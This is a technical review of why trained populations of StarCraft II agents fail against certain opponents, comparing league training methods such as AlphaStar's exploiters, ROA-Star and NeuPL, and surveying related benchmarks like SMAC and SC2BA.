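The opponent appears only in σ′, the slope of the curve, which is a positive number. Every opponent therefore pushes *v* in the same direction, towards a higher rating, and only the strength of the push varies. A small step in the direction for opponent *w*₁ changes the result against *w*₂ in proportion to the inner product of the two directions, which is

σ′(f(v) − f(w₁)) × σ′(f(v) − f(w₂)) × |∇f(v)|²

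None of these factors is negative, so improving against one opponent never hurts against another.

A learning signal can also fade without any conflict. In the Elo model, the slope of the win rate with respect to the agent's rating is proportional to W(1 − W), where W is the win rate. This product is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.0001 when the agent wins one game in 10,000, so an opponent the agent almost never beats pushes it in the right direction 2,500 times more weakly than an equal opponent does.

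Rock-paper-scissors has no such ratings. If a player chooses the three options with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, the directions that improve its win rate fastest, while keeping the total at 1, are:

| Opponent | Change in rock | Change in paper | Change in scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Paper** | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| **Scissors** | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The inner product of any two rows is −0.25. A player who starts with equal probabilities and moves ten percentage points from scissors to paper gains ten points against rock but loses five each against paper and scissors.

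Each column of the rock-paper-scissors payoff table adds up to zero, so a player that meets all three opponents equally often gets no training signal to change its strategy. This is true even of a player that always chooses rock and loses every game to paper. Training on the average can therefore leave an agent losing every game to one opponent, even when it could easily have avoided those losses.

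In StarCraft II, scouting reduces the conflict between lessons learned against different opponents, because an agent can see what its opponent is doing before choosing a response. The lessons still conflict over what the agent should do before it has that information, and over the values of the network's weights, which it uses against every opponent.

Garnelo and colleagues did not report how much the directions conflicted in StarCraft II, so conflict there is only inferred, and their win rates give that inference little support. Agents in the all-to-all population had the most opponents, so conflict should have hurt them most, yet that population's best agent won the most games. The plain cycle, which gave each agent a single opponent, did worst.

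### Every member can end up playing the same way

A mixture of agents protects a population only if its members lose to different opponents. If they all play alike, a strategy that beats one will beat the rest. Garnelo and colleagues showed how training together can make agents play alike, using two populations of 15 agents in a small cyclic game. In the population where agents trained against everyone, some groups moved through the strategies together. In the other, where each agent trained only against itself, the agents moved independently.

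The rectified Nash graph gave a direct example in StarCraft II when its equilibrium collapsed onto one agent. The rule behind it can also fail without such a collapse. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, added a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors that beats the other three, with these payoffs for the row player:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
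| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| **Fourth** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Suppose the population starts with only rock. The best response to rock is paper, and the best response to paper is scissors, so the population soon contains all three, and its equilibrium uses them equally. Under the rectified rule, each member now looks for a best response to the members it beats or ties. Rock beats scissors and ties itself, so it trains against an equal mix of rock and scissors. Against that mix, rock earns 0.5 on average and the fourth strategy only 0.4, so rock doesn't change. Paper and scissors don't change for the same reason, and training ends without finding the fourth strategy. An agent trained against all three members equally would have found it at once, because the fourth strategy earns 0.4 against them on average, while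 rock, paper and scissors each earn 0.

The resulting population is varied but loses most of its games to a strategy it could have discovered. Its payoff of −0.4 corresponds to a win rate of 30%. The example fails if the fourth strategy earns more than 0.5, which would leave the population with a win rate below 25%. McAleer and colleagues also found that the rectified method rarely reached an approximate equilibrium in randomly generated games.

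Researchers have therefore seen collapse in StarCraft II, but its link to the unbeaten test opponents is an inference. Collapse also doesn't easily explain why all five populations scored zero, because the all-to-all population did so despite having the most varied armies. However, army variety is only a rough guide to whether agents share a weakness.

### Agents forget opponents they no longer meet

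An agent uses the same network against every opponent. While an old opponent remains in training, a change that makes the agent worse against it lowers the agent's reward, and training corrects the change. Once the opponent is gone, training no longer corrects such changes. For example, an agent might learn to keep a detector at its base because its opponents build invisible Dark Templars. If they later stop, the detector wastes resources, and the agent gradually learns not to build it.

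A population can retain a strategy even if each of its agents keeps losing it. In the rock-paper-scissors variant with three hills, Garnelo and colleagues saw self-play agents move from hill to hill throughout training. These populations still covered about as many hills as some populations whose agents had settled, because the self-play agents were in different places at any one time. In the version with seven hills, agents in the more specialised populations switched hills one at a time. A population risks losing a strategy when its agents move together, because they all abandon it at about the same time.

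Forgetting is the best documented of these failures in StarCraft II. Vinyals and colleagues found that agents trained by pure self-play did worse against their own past versions than agents that kept practising against theirs. But the self-play agents still won 46% of games, on average, against the past version they found hardest to beat.

The 2021 populations kept no store of old opponents, so their agents had more opportunity to forget than AlphaStar's main agents did. All of them began by imitating human games, so some may have been able to beat a given test opponent at first and later lost that ability. This is a guess, because Garnelo and colleagues published no results for earlier versions of their agents against individual test opponents.

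### Four agents may be too few

If a population lacks some style of play, an agent can beat every member and still be unable to beat that style. Czarnecki and colleagues worked out how many members it takes to prevent this in an idealised "layered" game. Strategies in this game fall into layers, and each strategy beats everything in the layers below it, so cycles occur only within a layer. The layers are widest around the middle and narrow towards the top and bottom, like a spinning top.

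Suppose a population has a fixed size and repeatedly replaces its oldest member with a strategy that beats all the current members. Each newcomer must come from the strongest layer the population has reached or a higher one, because a strategy from a lower layer would lose to the member in the strongest layer. If newcomers keep coming from the same layer, a population at least as large as that layer eventually contains all of its strategies. The next newcomer has to beat them all, so it must come from a higher layer.

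The layers get narrower above the widest one, so a population that is large enough for the widest layer is also large enough for every layer above it. A population that starts below the widest layer needs as many members as that layer has strategies.

A population that is too small can cycle within a layer forever. For example, a layer could have seven strategies in a circle, numbered 0 to 6, each of which beats those one, two and four places ahead. For any two of them, exactly one other strategy beats both. A population of two that starts with 0 and 1 can add 6, then 4, 2, 0, 5, 3 and 1, and then 6 again. Each newcomer beats the whole population, yet the agents never get stronger. A population of three escapes this cycle because, once all its members are in the layer, it can add at most one more strategy from that layer before no strategy there beats all three. The theorem requires seven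 members in this case, so its condition is sufficient but can be far stricter than necessary.

Few real games divide so neatly, so Czarnecki and colleagues proved a similar result for the clusters produced by Nash clustering. If a population contains every member of some cluster, any new strategy that beats the entire population belongs to an earlier, stronger cluster. If the new strategy came from a later cluster, some mixture of the strategies in the full cluster would at least break even against it. This is impossible because the new strategy beats each of those strategies and therefore every mixture of them. The new strategy can't belong to the full cluster either, because it would already be in the population and would have to beat itself.

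"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" used tables of results from nine real games, including the AlphaStar league, to simulate how population size affects training. Each simulation began with the weakest strategies in the table. At each step, it replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, but above a critical size, almost all the simulations reached the strongest strategy. In the Disc game, an artificial game that is entirely cyclic like rock-paper-scissors, no population size stopped the cycling. A single agent was enough in a game where results depend only on Elo ratings.

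These simulations isolate the effect of population size because they look up each suitable newcomer in a table, so no agent has to learn. Real training has no such table. The StarCraft II results also came from AlphaStar's league, so they may not reflect the whole game. Sanjaya and colleagues ran similar simulations on human chess results and also found an abrupt change in performance as the population grew, though their "strategies" were ranges of ratings.

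Raising the limit on a population's size does not help if training cannot produce distinct new agents. When Liu and colleagues varied this limit in running-with-scissors, raising it beyond eight agents brought little benefit. The number of distinct agents levelled off at 12 even when there was room for more. The researchers suspect that reliable counter-strategies had become too hard to discover.

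The number of agents needed also depends on the training method. Many methods add one agent at a time and choose its training opponents using only the current members' results against one another. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any such rule there is a game in which the population either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. For a given rule, there is a game with 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses only three, where that rule would need at least 99 additions. Another rule, designed with knowledge of the whole payoff table, would need at most five. These games are worst cases built for a particular rule, and the results assume that every best response is exact.

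Nobody knows how many agents StarCraft II requires. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that measuring the widest layer would require working through every possible course of the game, which would be enough to solve it. They also argue that imitating humans reduces the number of agents needed, because it starts them at a high skill level, where there are fewer styles to cover. Four agents could be far too few or, in principle, enough. The effect of size on trained StarCraft II populations is therefore an inference from theory and simulations.

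### Agents need not learn to stop what they never face

The 2021 test opponents were modeled on AlphaStar's validation agents, one of which used a cannon rush, an early attack with Photon Cannons. The defender has to notice the first buildings and respond quickly. If no member of a population ever plays this way, its agents get no practice at noticing the buildings or responding to them.

Training may even remove a defence that an agent already had. Suppose that watching for a cannon rush costs an agent two percentage points of win rate in an ordinary game, because a worker spends time patrolling, but saves 80 points when a rush comes. If rushes make up a share *q* of training games, watching pays only when

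80q > 2(1 − q)

which requires *q* to be above 2.4%, or about one game in 41. Below that, an agent that maximises its average result does better to stop watching. It then loses to the first opponent that tries the rush, even though it learned exactly what its training rewarded.

This explanation does not require a flaw in the learning method, and it applies to all five interaction graphs, since none of them included the test opponents. AlphaStar's results suggest that varied training can make up for not practising against the test opponents. Its main agents did not train against the validation agents either, but Vinyals and colleagues found that they steadily improved against them. The main agents trained against exploiters and against main agents following human build orders, so they probably met many of the strategies the validation agents used. They also trained for much longer, and no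 experiment has separated the effect of variety from that of training time.

### How to tell the causes apart

Without the unpublished win-rate matrix, no one can say how much each cause contributed. Most of the measurements that would separate them also require saved agents or new training runs:

| Possible cause | Measurement | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| **No learning signal** | Train an agent against the unbeaten opponent alone, then against weaker versions of it first | The agent never wins the first way but does the second |
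| **Conflicting lessons** | Train one agent against that opponent alone and another against a mixture that includes it | Only the first agent learns to win |
| **Collapse** | Compare the four agents' win rates against each test opponent | All four have the same strengths and weaknesses |
| **Forgetting** | Play saved earlier versions against that opponent | An earlier version wins and later ones do not |
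| **Too few agents** | Repeat training with 4, 8, 16 and 32 agents, giving each the same number of games | The RPP rises above zero at some size |
| **Training-test mismatch** | Add a different agent with a similar strategy to training | The population soon starts to beat the test opponent |

Results from larger populations need careful interpretation, because extra agents also make it more likely that one of them happens to play like the test opponent. Scoring each population against newly trained opponents as well as the test set would help separate this effect from a real gain in robustness.

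Several causes can act together, and removing one may expose another. If a population has never met a cannon rush, adding a strong cannon rusher to its training removes that cause. But if the agents lose every game to it, they get no learning signal. A weaker rusher that they can sometimes beat would provide one.

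## Which training methods make a population harder to beat?

In StarCraft II, the best-supported method is to train exploiters to search for weaknesses in other agents, which then practise against the strategies the exploiters find. In a small-scale version of AlphaStar's training, adding exploiters raised the league's RPP from 6% to 62%. ROA-Star, a 2023 system, gave most of its exploiters a particular strategy to try. Its main agent won at least 44% of its games against every opponent in the comparison, while a retrained AlphaStar's lowest win rate was 1%. Both results depend heavily on opponents from the researchers' own training runs. Neither project reported a minimum win rate or an RPP against a large set of strong opponents from outside its leagues.

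### How a league trains

Every learner in the AlphaStar league began as an agent that imitated people. Vinyals and colleagues trained one such agent for each race, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then refined it on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Twelve learners started reinforcement learning from these agents, under different rules:

| Learners | Training opponents | When the league stores a frozen copy | What the learner does next |
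|---|---|---|---|
| **Main agents (3)** | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% old main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Carries on |
| **Main exploiters (3)** | Current main agents, or their earlier versions | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always goes back to imitating people |
| **League exploiters (6)** | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | Goes back to imitating people 25% of the time |

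At AlphaStar's speed, 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. A frozen copy never learns again, but the learners can keep meeting it. Suppose the main agents defend badly against a cannon rush. The league could fix this as follows:

1. A main exploiter that has just gone back to imitating people tries the attack and finds that it works.
2. It practises until it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games. The league stores a frozen copy, and the exploiter starts again.
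3. The main agents meet the copy in training. They lose at first, so the matchmaking gives them more games against it.
4. Once they can stop the attack, they rarely meet the copy. If they later forget the defence, they start losing to it and the extra games return.

This process deals with both unfamiliar strategies and forgetting. It also gives an exploiter that loses nearly every game some wins to learn from. A main exploiter plays earlier versions of the main agents half the time, and whenever its chance of winning is below 20%.

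League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. These strategies may have obvious weaknesses, which main exploiters do not target. DeepMind compared exploiters to friends who help a player train by exposing flaws, rather than trying to beat everyone themselves.

The resets are meant to keep the exploiters varied. An agent newly trained to imitate people can play many strategies, whereas one that has trained for days on a single attack may only get better at that attack.

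Human games also influence training after the start, because agents are penalised for straying from human play and rewarded for following human build orders. DeepMind's explanation is that agents otherwise drop strategies that are harder to improve, which then look even worse because the agents no longer practise them.

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human data added to an agent's Elo rating:

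| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning without human data** | 149 |
| **Imitation only** | 936 |
| **Imitation, then reinforcement learning** | 1,020 |
| **The same, plus the penalty for straying** | 1,400 |
| **The same, plus human build orders** | 1,540 |

Adding reinforcement learning to imitation raised the rating by only 84 points. Adding the penalty for drifting away from human play raised it by another 380. Starting from human play was therefore much less useful without the penalty. These ratings measure average strength, so they do not show whether human data also removed bad matchups.

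### Choosing the next opponent

Fictitious self-play trains an agent against all past players equally often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of agents converges to a Nash equilibrium if each new agent is an exact best response to the past ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that in practice, an agent can waste many games on opponents far too weak for it to learn much from.

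Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) chooses opponents according to the agent's win rates. Let W(A, B) be the probability that agent A beats the frozen player B. The probability of choosing B for the next game is

f(W(A, B)) / the sum of f(W(A, C)) over all candidates C

The function f decides which opponents get priority. AlphaStar used two versions:

- **Hard:** f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where p is a positive number. The more often the agent loses to an opponent, the more often it meets that opponent.
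- **Variance:** f(x) = x(1 − x). The agent mostly meets opponents near its own level.

For example, suppose an agent has three possible opponents and beats them in 90%, 50% and 0% of games. With p = 2, the hard weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 1. They add up to 1.26, so the third opponent gets 1/1.26, or about 79% of the games. The variance weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 0.34:

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal shares | Hard, p = 2 | Variance |
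|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 33% | 1% | 26% |
| **50%** | 33% | 20% | 74% |
| **0%** | 33% | 79% | 0% |

The hard weighting focuses training on the hardest opponents. As p grows, the agent plays nearly all its games against the single hardest one. As p approaches zero, the games are split equally, except that an opponent the agent always beats still gets none. Vinyals and colleagues made the hard weighting the default because a good average can hide weaknesses, and a rare but effective exploit would get very few games in an equal mixture.

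If the third opponent really is unbeatable, the agent spends 79% of its games learning nothing from the result. The variance weighting avoids this, and AlphaStar used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling. The weighting also favours opponents against whom a small improvement changes the win rate most, because x(1 − x) is proportional to the slope of the Elo curve.

But with variance weighting, an agent that loses its first few games to an opponent can have an estimated win rate of zero. It then never plays that opponent again and cannot find out whether it has improved. To avoid this, *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), which uses a simpler strategy game, estimates win rates from the last 32 games in a way that never gives exactly zero. It also divides 10% of games equally among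 opponents. If an agent had lost all 32 games to an opponent, its estimated win rate would be 1/34, or about 3%. In the example above, that opponent would then get about 10% of the agent's games.

### How much did exploiters help AlphaStar?

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in smaller experiments on one map, with Protoss on both sides and up to 10 billion steps of training. They compared three leagues:

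| League | Elo of the main agents | RPP of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| **Main agents only** | 1,540 | 6% |
| **Plus main exploiters** | 1,693 | 35% |
| **Plus league exploiters** | 1,824 | 62% |

The main agents alone could guarantee a win rate of only 6%, while the league with both kinds of exploiter could guarantee 62%. An even match would be 50%.

Part of that increase may come from the league having more members, since the equilibrium can include exploiters as well as main agents. The full league could therefore score higher even if its main agents had not improved. The Elo ratings, which cover only the main agents, show that they did improve. A lead of 284 points corresponds to winning about 67% of games.

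The experiment also doesn't fully explain why the main agents improved. If the 10-billion-step limit applied to each learner, the larger leagues used more total computing power. Also, 40 of the 57 opponents used for the Elo ratings came from AlphaStar's full league, so they probably resembled the training opponents in a league with exploiters more than those in a league without them.

A second set of experiments changed only how main agents chose past versions to play:

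| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| **All past versions equally** | 1,143 | 69% |
| **Past versions chosen by PFSP** | 1,273 | 70% |
| **Self-play only** | 1,519 | 46% |
| **Half self-play, half PFSP** | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play came within 21 Elo points of the combined method, a gap at which the stronger agent would win about 53% of games. But self-play's lowest win rate against past versions was 25 percentage points below the combined method's. The self-play agent forgot much more, which the Elo ratings barely show.

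The minimum win rate is no better by itself, because it measures each agent against its own past versions, and a weak agent's past versions are easy to beat. PFSP without self-play scored 70%, but its agent was 246 Elo points weaker than the self-play agent. Only the combined method did well on both measures.

### Unfamiliar opponents and human players

The best evidence of how well AlphaStar's main agents handle strategies from outside the league comes from their games against 17 validation agents. The main agents improved against these opponents, which Vinyals and colleagues interpret as a sign of growing robustness.

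According to the caption of the corresponding figure, the plotted value is the share of validation agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 of 160 games, and it rose steadily, which would mean the main agents got worse. However, the axis of the published figure is labelled "Validation strategies beaten (%)", which agrees with the main text, so the caption probably swaps the winner and loser.

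Even on that reading, the count does not show how badly a main agent did against the strategies it failed to beat, and the paper does not give a minimum win rate or an RPP against the validation agents. The final AlphaStar's perfect minimum win rate in *AlphaStar Unplugged* adds little evidence, because the seven opponents there were probably not very varied.

Human players are a more varied test. On Battle.net, the final agents earned these ratings:

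| Race | Rating | Wins in the final 30 games |
|---|---|---|
| **Protoss** | 6,275 | 25 |
| **Terran** | 6,048 | 18 |
| **Zerg** | 5,835 | 18 |

The agents played anonymously, and the researchers stopped an earlier round of testing after someone identified AlphaStar. They acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

The game recordings suggest that AlphaStar had some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, and that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively. *TStarBot-X* describes a game in which a human hid a worker in the fog near AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar seemed to ignore it and lost to an attack by workers and Spine Crawlers, which are defensive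 structures.

AlphaStar lost to a human cannon rush even though one of the 17 validation agents used that strategy and AlphaStar had improved against the validation set as a whole. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player who advised the project, said in 2019 that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

### Copying the league with less computing power

Each of AlphaStar's 12 learners used 32 of Google's TPUs, which are chips designed for machine learning, for 44 days. That makes 384 TPUs, or about 46 years of work for a single one. Two later projects at the Chinese company Tencent used less hardware, but they also trained only one race on one map:

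| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | 384 TPUs | 288 GPUs | 256 GPUs |
| **Games running at once** | 192,000 | 6,300 | About 9,600 |
| **Training time** | 44 days | 33 days | 50 days |
| **Races** | All three | Zerg | Protoss |

The chips differ, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The TStarBot-X team estimated that AlphaStar's whole league processed training data about 50 times as fast as theirs.

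AlphaStar's league design worked poorly when tried on a smaller system. The main agent kept improving, but within five days the whole league was building mostly the same five Zerg units. Part of the problem was that each time an exploiter went back to imitating people, it had to catch up with a main agent that had never stopped training. AlphaStar's exploiters could do so in a day or two. On the smaller system, the same amount of training would have taken more than ten days, and exploiters with less training were too weak to find anything useful.

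The team replaced most of them with exploiters that had a head start:

- **Specific exploiters** start from agents that imitated games with a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers.
- **Evolutionary exploiters** start from whichever earlier exploiter of this kind does best against the main agent.
- **Adaptive evolutionary exploiters** start from an earlier one that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, if there is one. This keeps both sides winning often enough to learn.

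With these exploiters, the league kept a much wider range of units. The researchers also wrote rules for a few critical situations and rewarded the agent for following them. Some of these rules covered the counters that the finished agent used against Lurkers and Mutalisks, so its ability to adapt to those opponents is not purely a result of league training.

TStarBot-X won 13 of 14 games against three human players, two of them in Master, the league just below Grandmaster. All three played Zerg, although the two Master players specialised in other races. Each human played the agent four or five times in a row, which gave them some chance to adapt but little time to find a reliable exploit.

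The agent beat the game's built-in opponents without having trained against them, but the paper does not give a worst-case score against unfamiliar agents. It also describes a mistake the main agent learned in training. For a time, the main agent built anti-air defences against any opponent who walled off a base, even when it had seen no sign of air units. One strong exploiter in its league always followed a wall with Mutalisks, which fly, and the main agent had learned to expect the same from every opponent. Training against an exploiter can therefore create a new weakness while fixing an old one.

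### Putting a population into one network

NeuPL (Liu et al., 2022) makes training a population more efficient by storing all its strategies in one neural network. An extra input specifies which mixture of opponents to beat, and the network changes its behaviour accordingly. New strategies therefore don't have to learn common skills, such as moving around, from scratch.

All the strategies train at the same time. If each is to be a best response to the equilibrium of those before it, the population grows like this:

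1. The first strategy is fixed, and the second trains to beat it.
2. Once the second strategy enters the equilibrium mixture of the first two, the third has a new mixture to beat.
3. If a strategy never enters the equilibrium, the next one keeps the same goal, and the population effectively contains fewer strategies.

Liu and colleagues compared NeuPL with policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a standard method that trains one agent at a time against a mixture of the earlier ones. In running-with-scissors, a NeuPL population of eight had a better than even RPP against PSRO populations of eight. This remained true when PSRO had twice as much training.

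The populations trained separately, so this is a worst-case result against unfamiliar opponents, and the StarCraft II leagues mostly lack such evidence. But each opposing population had only eight agents, and Liu and colleagues tested NeuPL on rock-paper-scissors, running-with-scissors and a simulated football game, not on StarCraft II. Sharing a network might also give strategies the same blind spots in a longer game, which these experiments were not designed to measure.

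### Giving exploiters a plan

ROA-Star keeps AlphaStar's basic league, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, but changes how the exploiters search. Huang and colleagues retrained AlphaStar on their own hardware and found that its exploiters gradually stopped beating the main agent.

Vinyals and colleagues had similarly found that the performance of AlphaStar's main exploiters fell during training, which they took as evidence that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that the exploiters had instead become worse at finding weaknesses that still existed. As the main agent gets stronger, an exploiter that explores freely is less likely to find a winning plan before its time runs out.

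ROA-Star therefore gives most exploiters a fixed strategy from a list of 193, all taken from human games. Every time an exploiter resets, it gets one of three roles:

- **Exploitative (30% of resets):** it starts as a copy of the current main agent, takes one of the strategies with which the main agent wins most often, and refines the details.
- **Explorative (50%):** it starts from human imitation and takes a strategy that the main agent carries out badly, which usually means one it has neglected.
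- **Unrestricted (20%):** it explores freely, as in AlphaStar.

Explorative exploiters get a reward for each correct item in the build order, up to the first mistake. AlphaStar's reward measured how closely the agent's whole build order matched the target, so an agent could earn much of it by building the common units and leaving out the crucial ones. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on six neglected build orders. The agent never completed any of them with AlphaStar's reward. With the new method, it got the last item right between 50% and 80% of the time once the earlier ones were in place.

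ROA-Star also trains its agents to scout. A separate model, trained on human games, predicts what the opponent has built out of sight. Let H(t) be the model's prediction error at time t. Every 30 seconds, the agent gets a reward of

max(H(t) − the lowest H in the next 30 seconds, 0)

If scouting reduces the prediction error from 5 to 3, the reward is 2. If the error rises, the reward is 0 rather than negative, because predictions become harder as the game goes on.

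Versions with different combinations of these changes each trained for five days and were compared by their main agent's lowest win rate against the other main agents. The retrained AlphaStar scored 6%. Adding either the new exploiters or the scouting system raised this to about 20%, and adding both raised it to 50%. Giving exploiters random strategies from the list raised it to only 12%, so choosing strategies according to the main agent's record seems to matter.

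A longer comparison used ten days of training and every agent from both leagues, with 100 games per pair:

| | Retrained AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| **Main agent's lowest win rate** | 1% | 44% |
| **Main agent's average win rate** | 70% | 84% |
| **League's RPP against the other league** | 22% | 78% |

AlphaStar's win rate averaged 70%, but at least one opponent beat it 99 times in 100. That opponent was probably from ROA-Star's league, since AlphaStar's own exploiters had largely stopped winning. If so, AlphaStar's main agent had a severe weakness that its own league was no longer exposing, which supports Huang and colleagues' explanation.

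The comparison favours ROA-Star in one respect. The test opponents included both leagues, and each main agent had practised against earlier members of its own league, but AlphaStar's exploiters were weaker. Opponents unfamiliar to both agents would have made the test fairer. The retrained AlphaStar also had far less computing power than the original, and TStarBot-X had already shown that AlphaStar's design performs worse at small scale. The result therefore does not show how ROA-Star would compare with DeepMind's original agents.

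One smaller experiment did use opponents from outside the leagues. Huang and colleagues trained four agents to follow fixed strategies, much as AlphaStar's team made its validation agents, and tested five-day versions of AlphaStar with and without the scouting system:

| Opponent's strategy | Without scouting system | With scouting system |
|---|---|---|
| **Void Ray attack** | 54% | 60% |
| **Hidden Dark Templar building** | 50% | 56% |
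| **Stalker attack** | 22% | 52% |
| **Disruptor attack** | 48% | 58% |

The lowest win rate against any of the four opponents rose from 22% to 52%. This is the most direct evidence from a StarCraft II league that a change in training can remove a bad matchup with an unfamiliar agent. However, four opponents is a small sample, and the researchers chose the strategies those opponents used.

### Twenty games against the same professional

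Huang and colleagues also tested repeated play, which could not be measured in AlphaStar's anonymous games. Three professional Protoss players, Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, each played ROA-Star 20 times on a single map, with ten games in one session and ten more a week later. They could study recordings between games, and the researchers encouraged them to try different strategies and look for weaknesses.

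ROA-Star drew 10–10 with each of Jieshi and MacSed and beat Cyan 12–8, winning 32 of 60 games in total. It also played two best-of-three matches against herO, who was then ranked second in the world among Protoss players, winning one 2–0 and losing the other 1–2.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals found no strategy that could keep beating ROA-Star. The total scores are consistent with this, but the agent's win rate fell as the players learned more about it. It led all three players early on, but its series against Jieshi and MacSed ended level, so it must have lost more games than it won against them after its early lead. Twenty games are too few to tell whether the decline would have continued.

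The players' incentives also differed. Jieshi and MacSed chose to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss, while Cyan took a flat fee and had the worst result. With only three players, this link could easily be chance, but a test for weaknesses works best when the opponents have a strong reason to find them.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work uses language models instead of large leagues. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) fine-tunes a language model and ranks agents by Elo, with five games per pairing for each race. Elo can hide a single bad matchup. Five games also leave the win rate uncertain, since an agent that lost all five could still have a true win rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence.

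Newer experiments with populations come from simpler games, and their results differ on whether a population is necessary. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) trained agents for Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. Self-play alone produced an overly aggressive agent that opponents could exploit. The final agent, trained with a modified reward and then against a population, beat the self-play agent in 78% of games and the version without population training in 70%. It also reached the top 25 on the human leaderboard.

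A year later, Straka and Schmid (2026) dropped population training, imitation and the extra rewards in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent still reached first place among more than 5,000 players, so a population is evidently not needed to top that leaderboard. But a leaderboard mostly measures average strength, as AlphaStar's Battle.net ratings did, so the agent could still have a weakness that a determined opponent would find.

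*Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a study of a card game, gives a reason to be careful with scores from inside a league. It compared several training recipes in a playoff between the trained agents and in games against four outside opponents: a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models. One recipe had its agents keep playing a large share of their training games against fixed opponents instead of copies of themselves. It ranked first against all four outside opponents but near the bottom of the playoff. If something similar happens in StarCraft II, choosing a training method by its league results could mean rejecting the one that does best against outside opponents.

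## Do other StarCraft benchmarks test the same difficulty?

Most other StarCraft benchmarks don't test the same difficulty. Several have only one scripted opponent, others score agents against the opponents they trained on, and nearly all report an average. The closest match is SMAC-HARD, a 2024 test on a set of small battles. On 12 of its 23 maps, teams trained with each of four methods had a win rate of zero once the enemy used unfamiliar tactics.

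A benchmark can reveal an opponent that a whole population never beats only if it includes one, which is more likely when the opponents play in varied ways and the agents have not practised against them. The published score must also show the bad matchup, which an average usually hides.

### One enemy with one plan

SMAC, introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), limits each unit's view to the area around it. The paper describes the enemy as the game's built-in AI at a high difficulty level. *SMAClite* (2023) cast doubt on this description by changing only the difficulty setting on three maps. The enemy units behaved identically, and agents that acted at random got the same rewards to at least ten decimal places. Apparently the built-in AI gives these units no orders. A script in each map orders them once to advance towards a point, usually where the agents' team starts,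 and to attack whatever they meet.

By 2022, the best algorithms won almost every battle on most SMAC maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much skill this required. They trained teams whose agents knew only which unit they controlled and how many steps had passed. On some maps, including one with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, these teams won as often as teams that could see the battle. The teams that couldn't see failed completely on only four maps. Battles on each map always started the same way and the enemy was always given the same order, so agents could often win by memorising a sequence of actions.

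SMACv2 therefore changes the unit types and starting positions from battle to battle, and uses more realistic sight and attack ranges. Memorised sequences fail on all its maps. The enemy is still the built-in AI, however, so agents face many situations but only one style of opponent. For studying unbeaten opponents, both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest.

Two-Bridge, which Panda and colleagues released in March 2026, makes the task longer and also keeps a single opponent. A team of five Marines starts on a map divided by a cliff, with two bridges across it. The team has five minutes to reach a beacon or kill every enemy. There is no economy or fog of war, and the enemies stand still until provoked.

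Panda and colleagues trained three standard algorithms (MaskPPO, MAPPO and QMIX) for 10 million steps each, with three random seeds, on nine variants of the map. Win rates clearly improved only in the three variants where the beacon was close to the team. In the other six, where the enemy was closer or both goals were equally far away, win rates fluctuated and mostly stayed below 60%. Combat wins were rare even when the team had five Marines against three.

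Most of the failures were timeouts rather than defeats by the enemy. Two-Bridge tests whether agents can find a plan and stick to it over many steps, which is one part of the full game's difficulty. Its low scores don't measure how well agents cope with different opponents.

### Teams that learn against each other

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StarCraft+*, replaced the scripted enemy with trained teams. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) had already let both sides of a SMAC battle learn, on two maps. The newer benchmark, SC2BA (short for StarCraft II Battle Arena), has more maps and compares eight algorithms in two modes:

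- **Paired:** two algorithms train against each other for 10 million steps, so each faces an opponent that keeps changing.
- **Mixed:** one algorithm trains for 2 million steps against nine frozen opponents, and the program picks one of them at random for each battle. Eight of the nine come from different algorithms, and the ninth is the built-in AI.

In paired mode, no algorithm came first on all seven maps where the two sides had equal forces. In mixed mode, the best algorithm, DOP, won about 80% of battles on average over ten maps. With five Marines against six, no algorithm won more than half of its battles.

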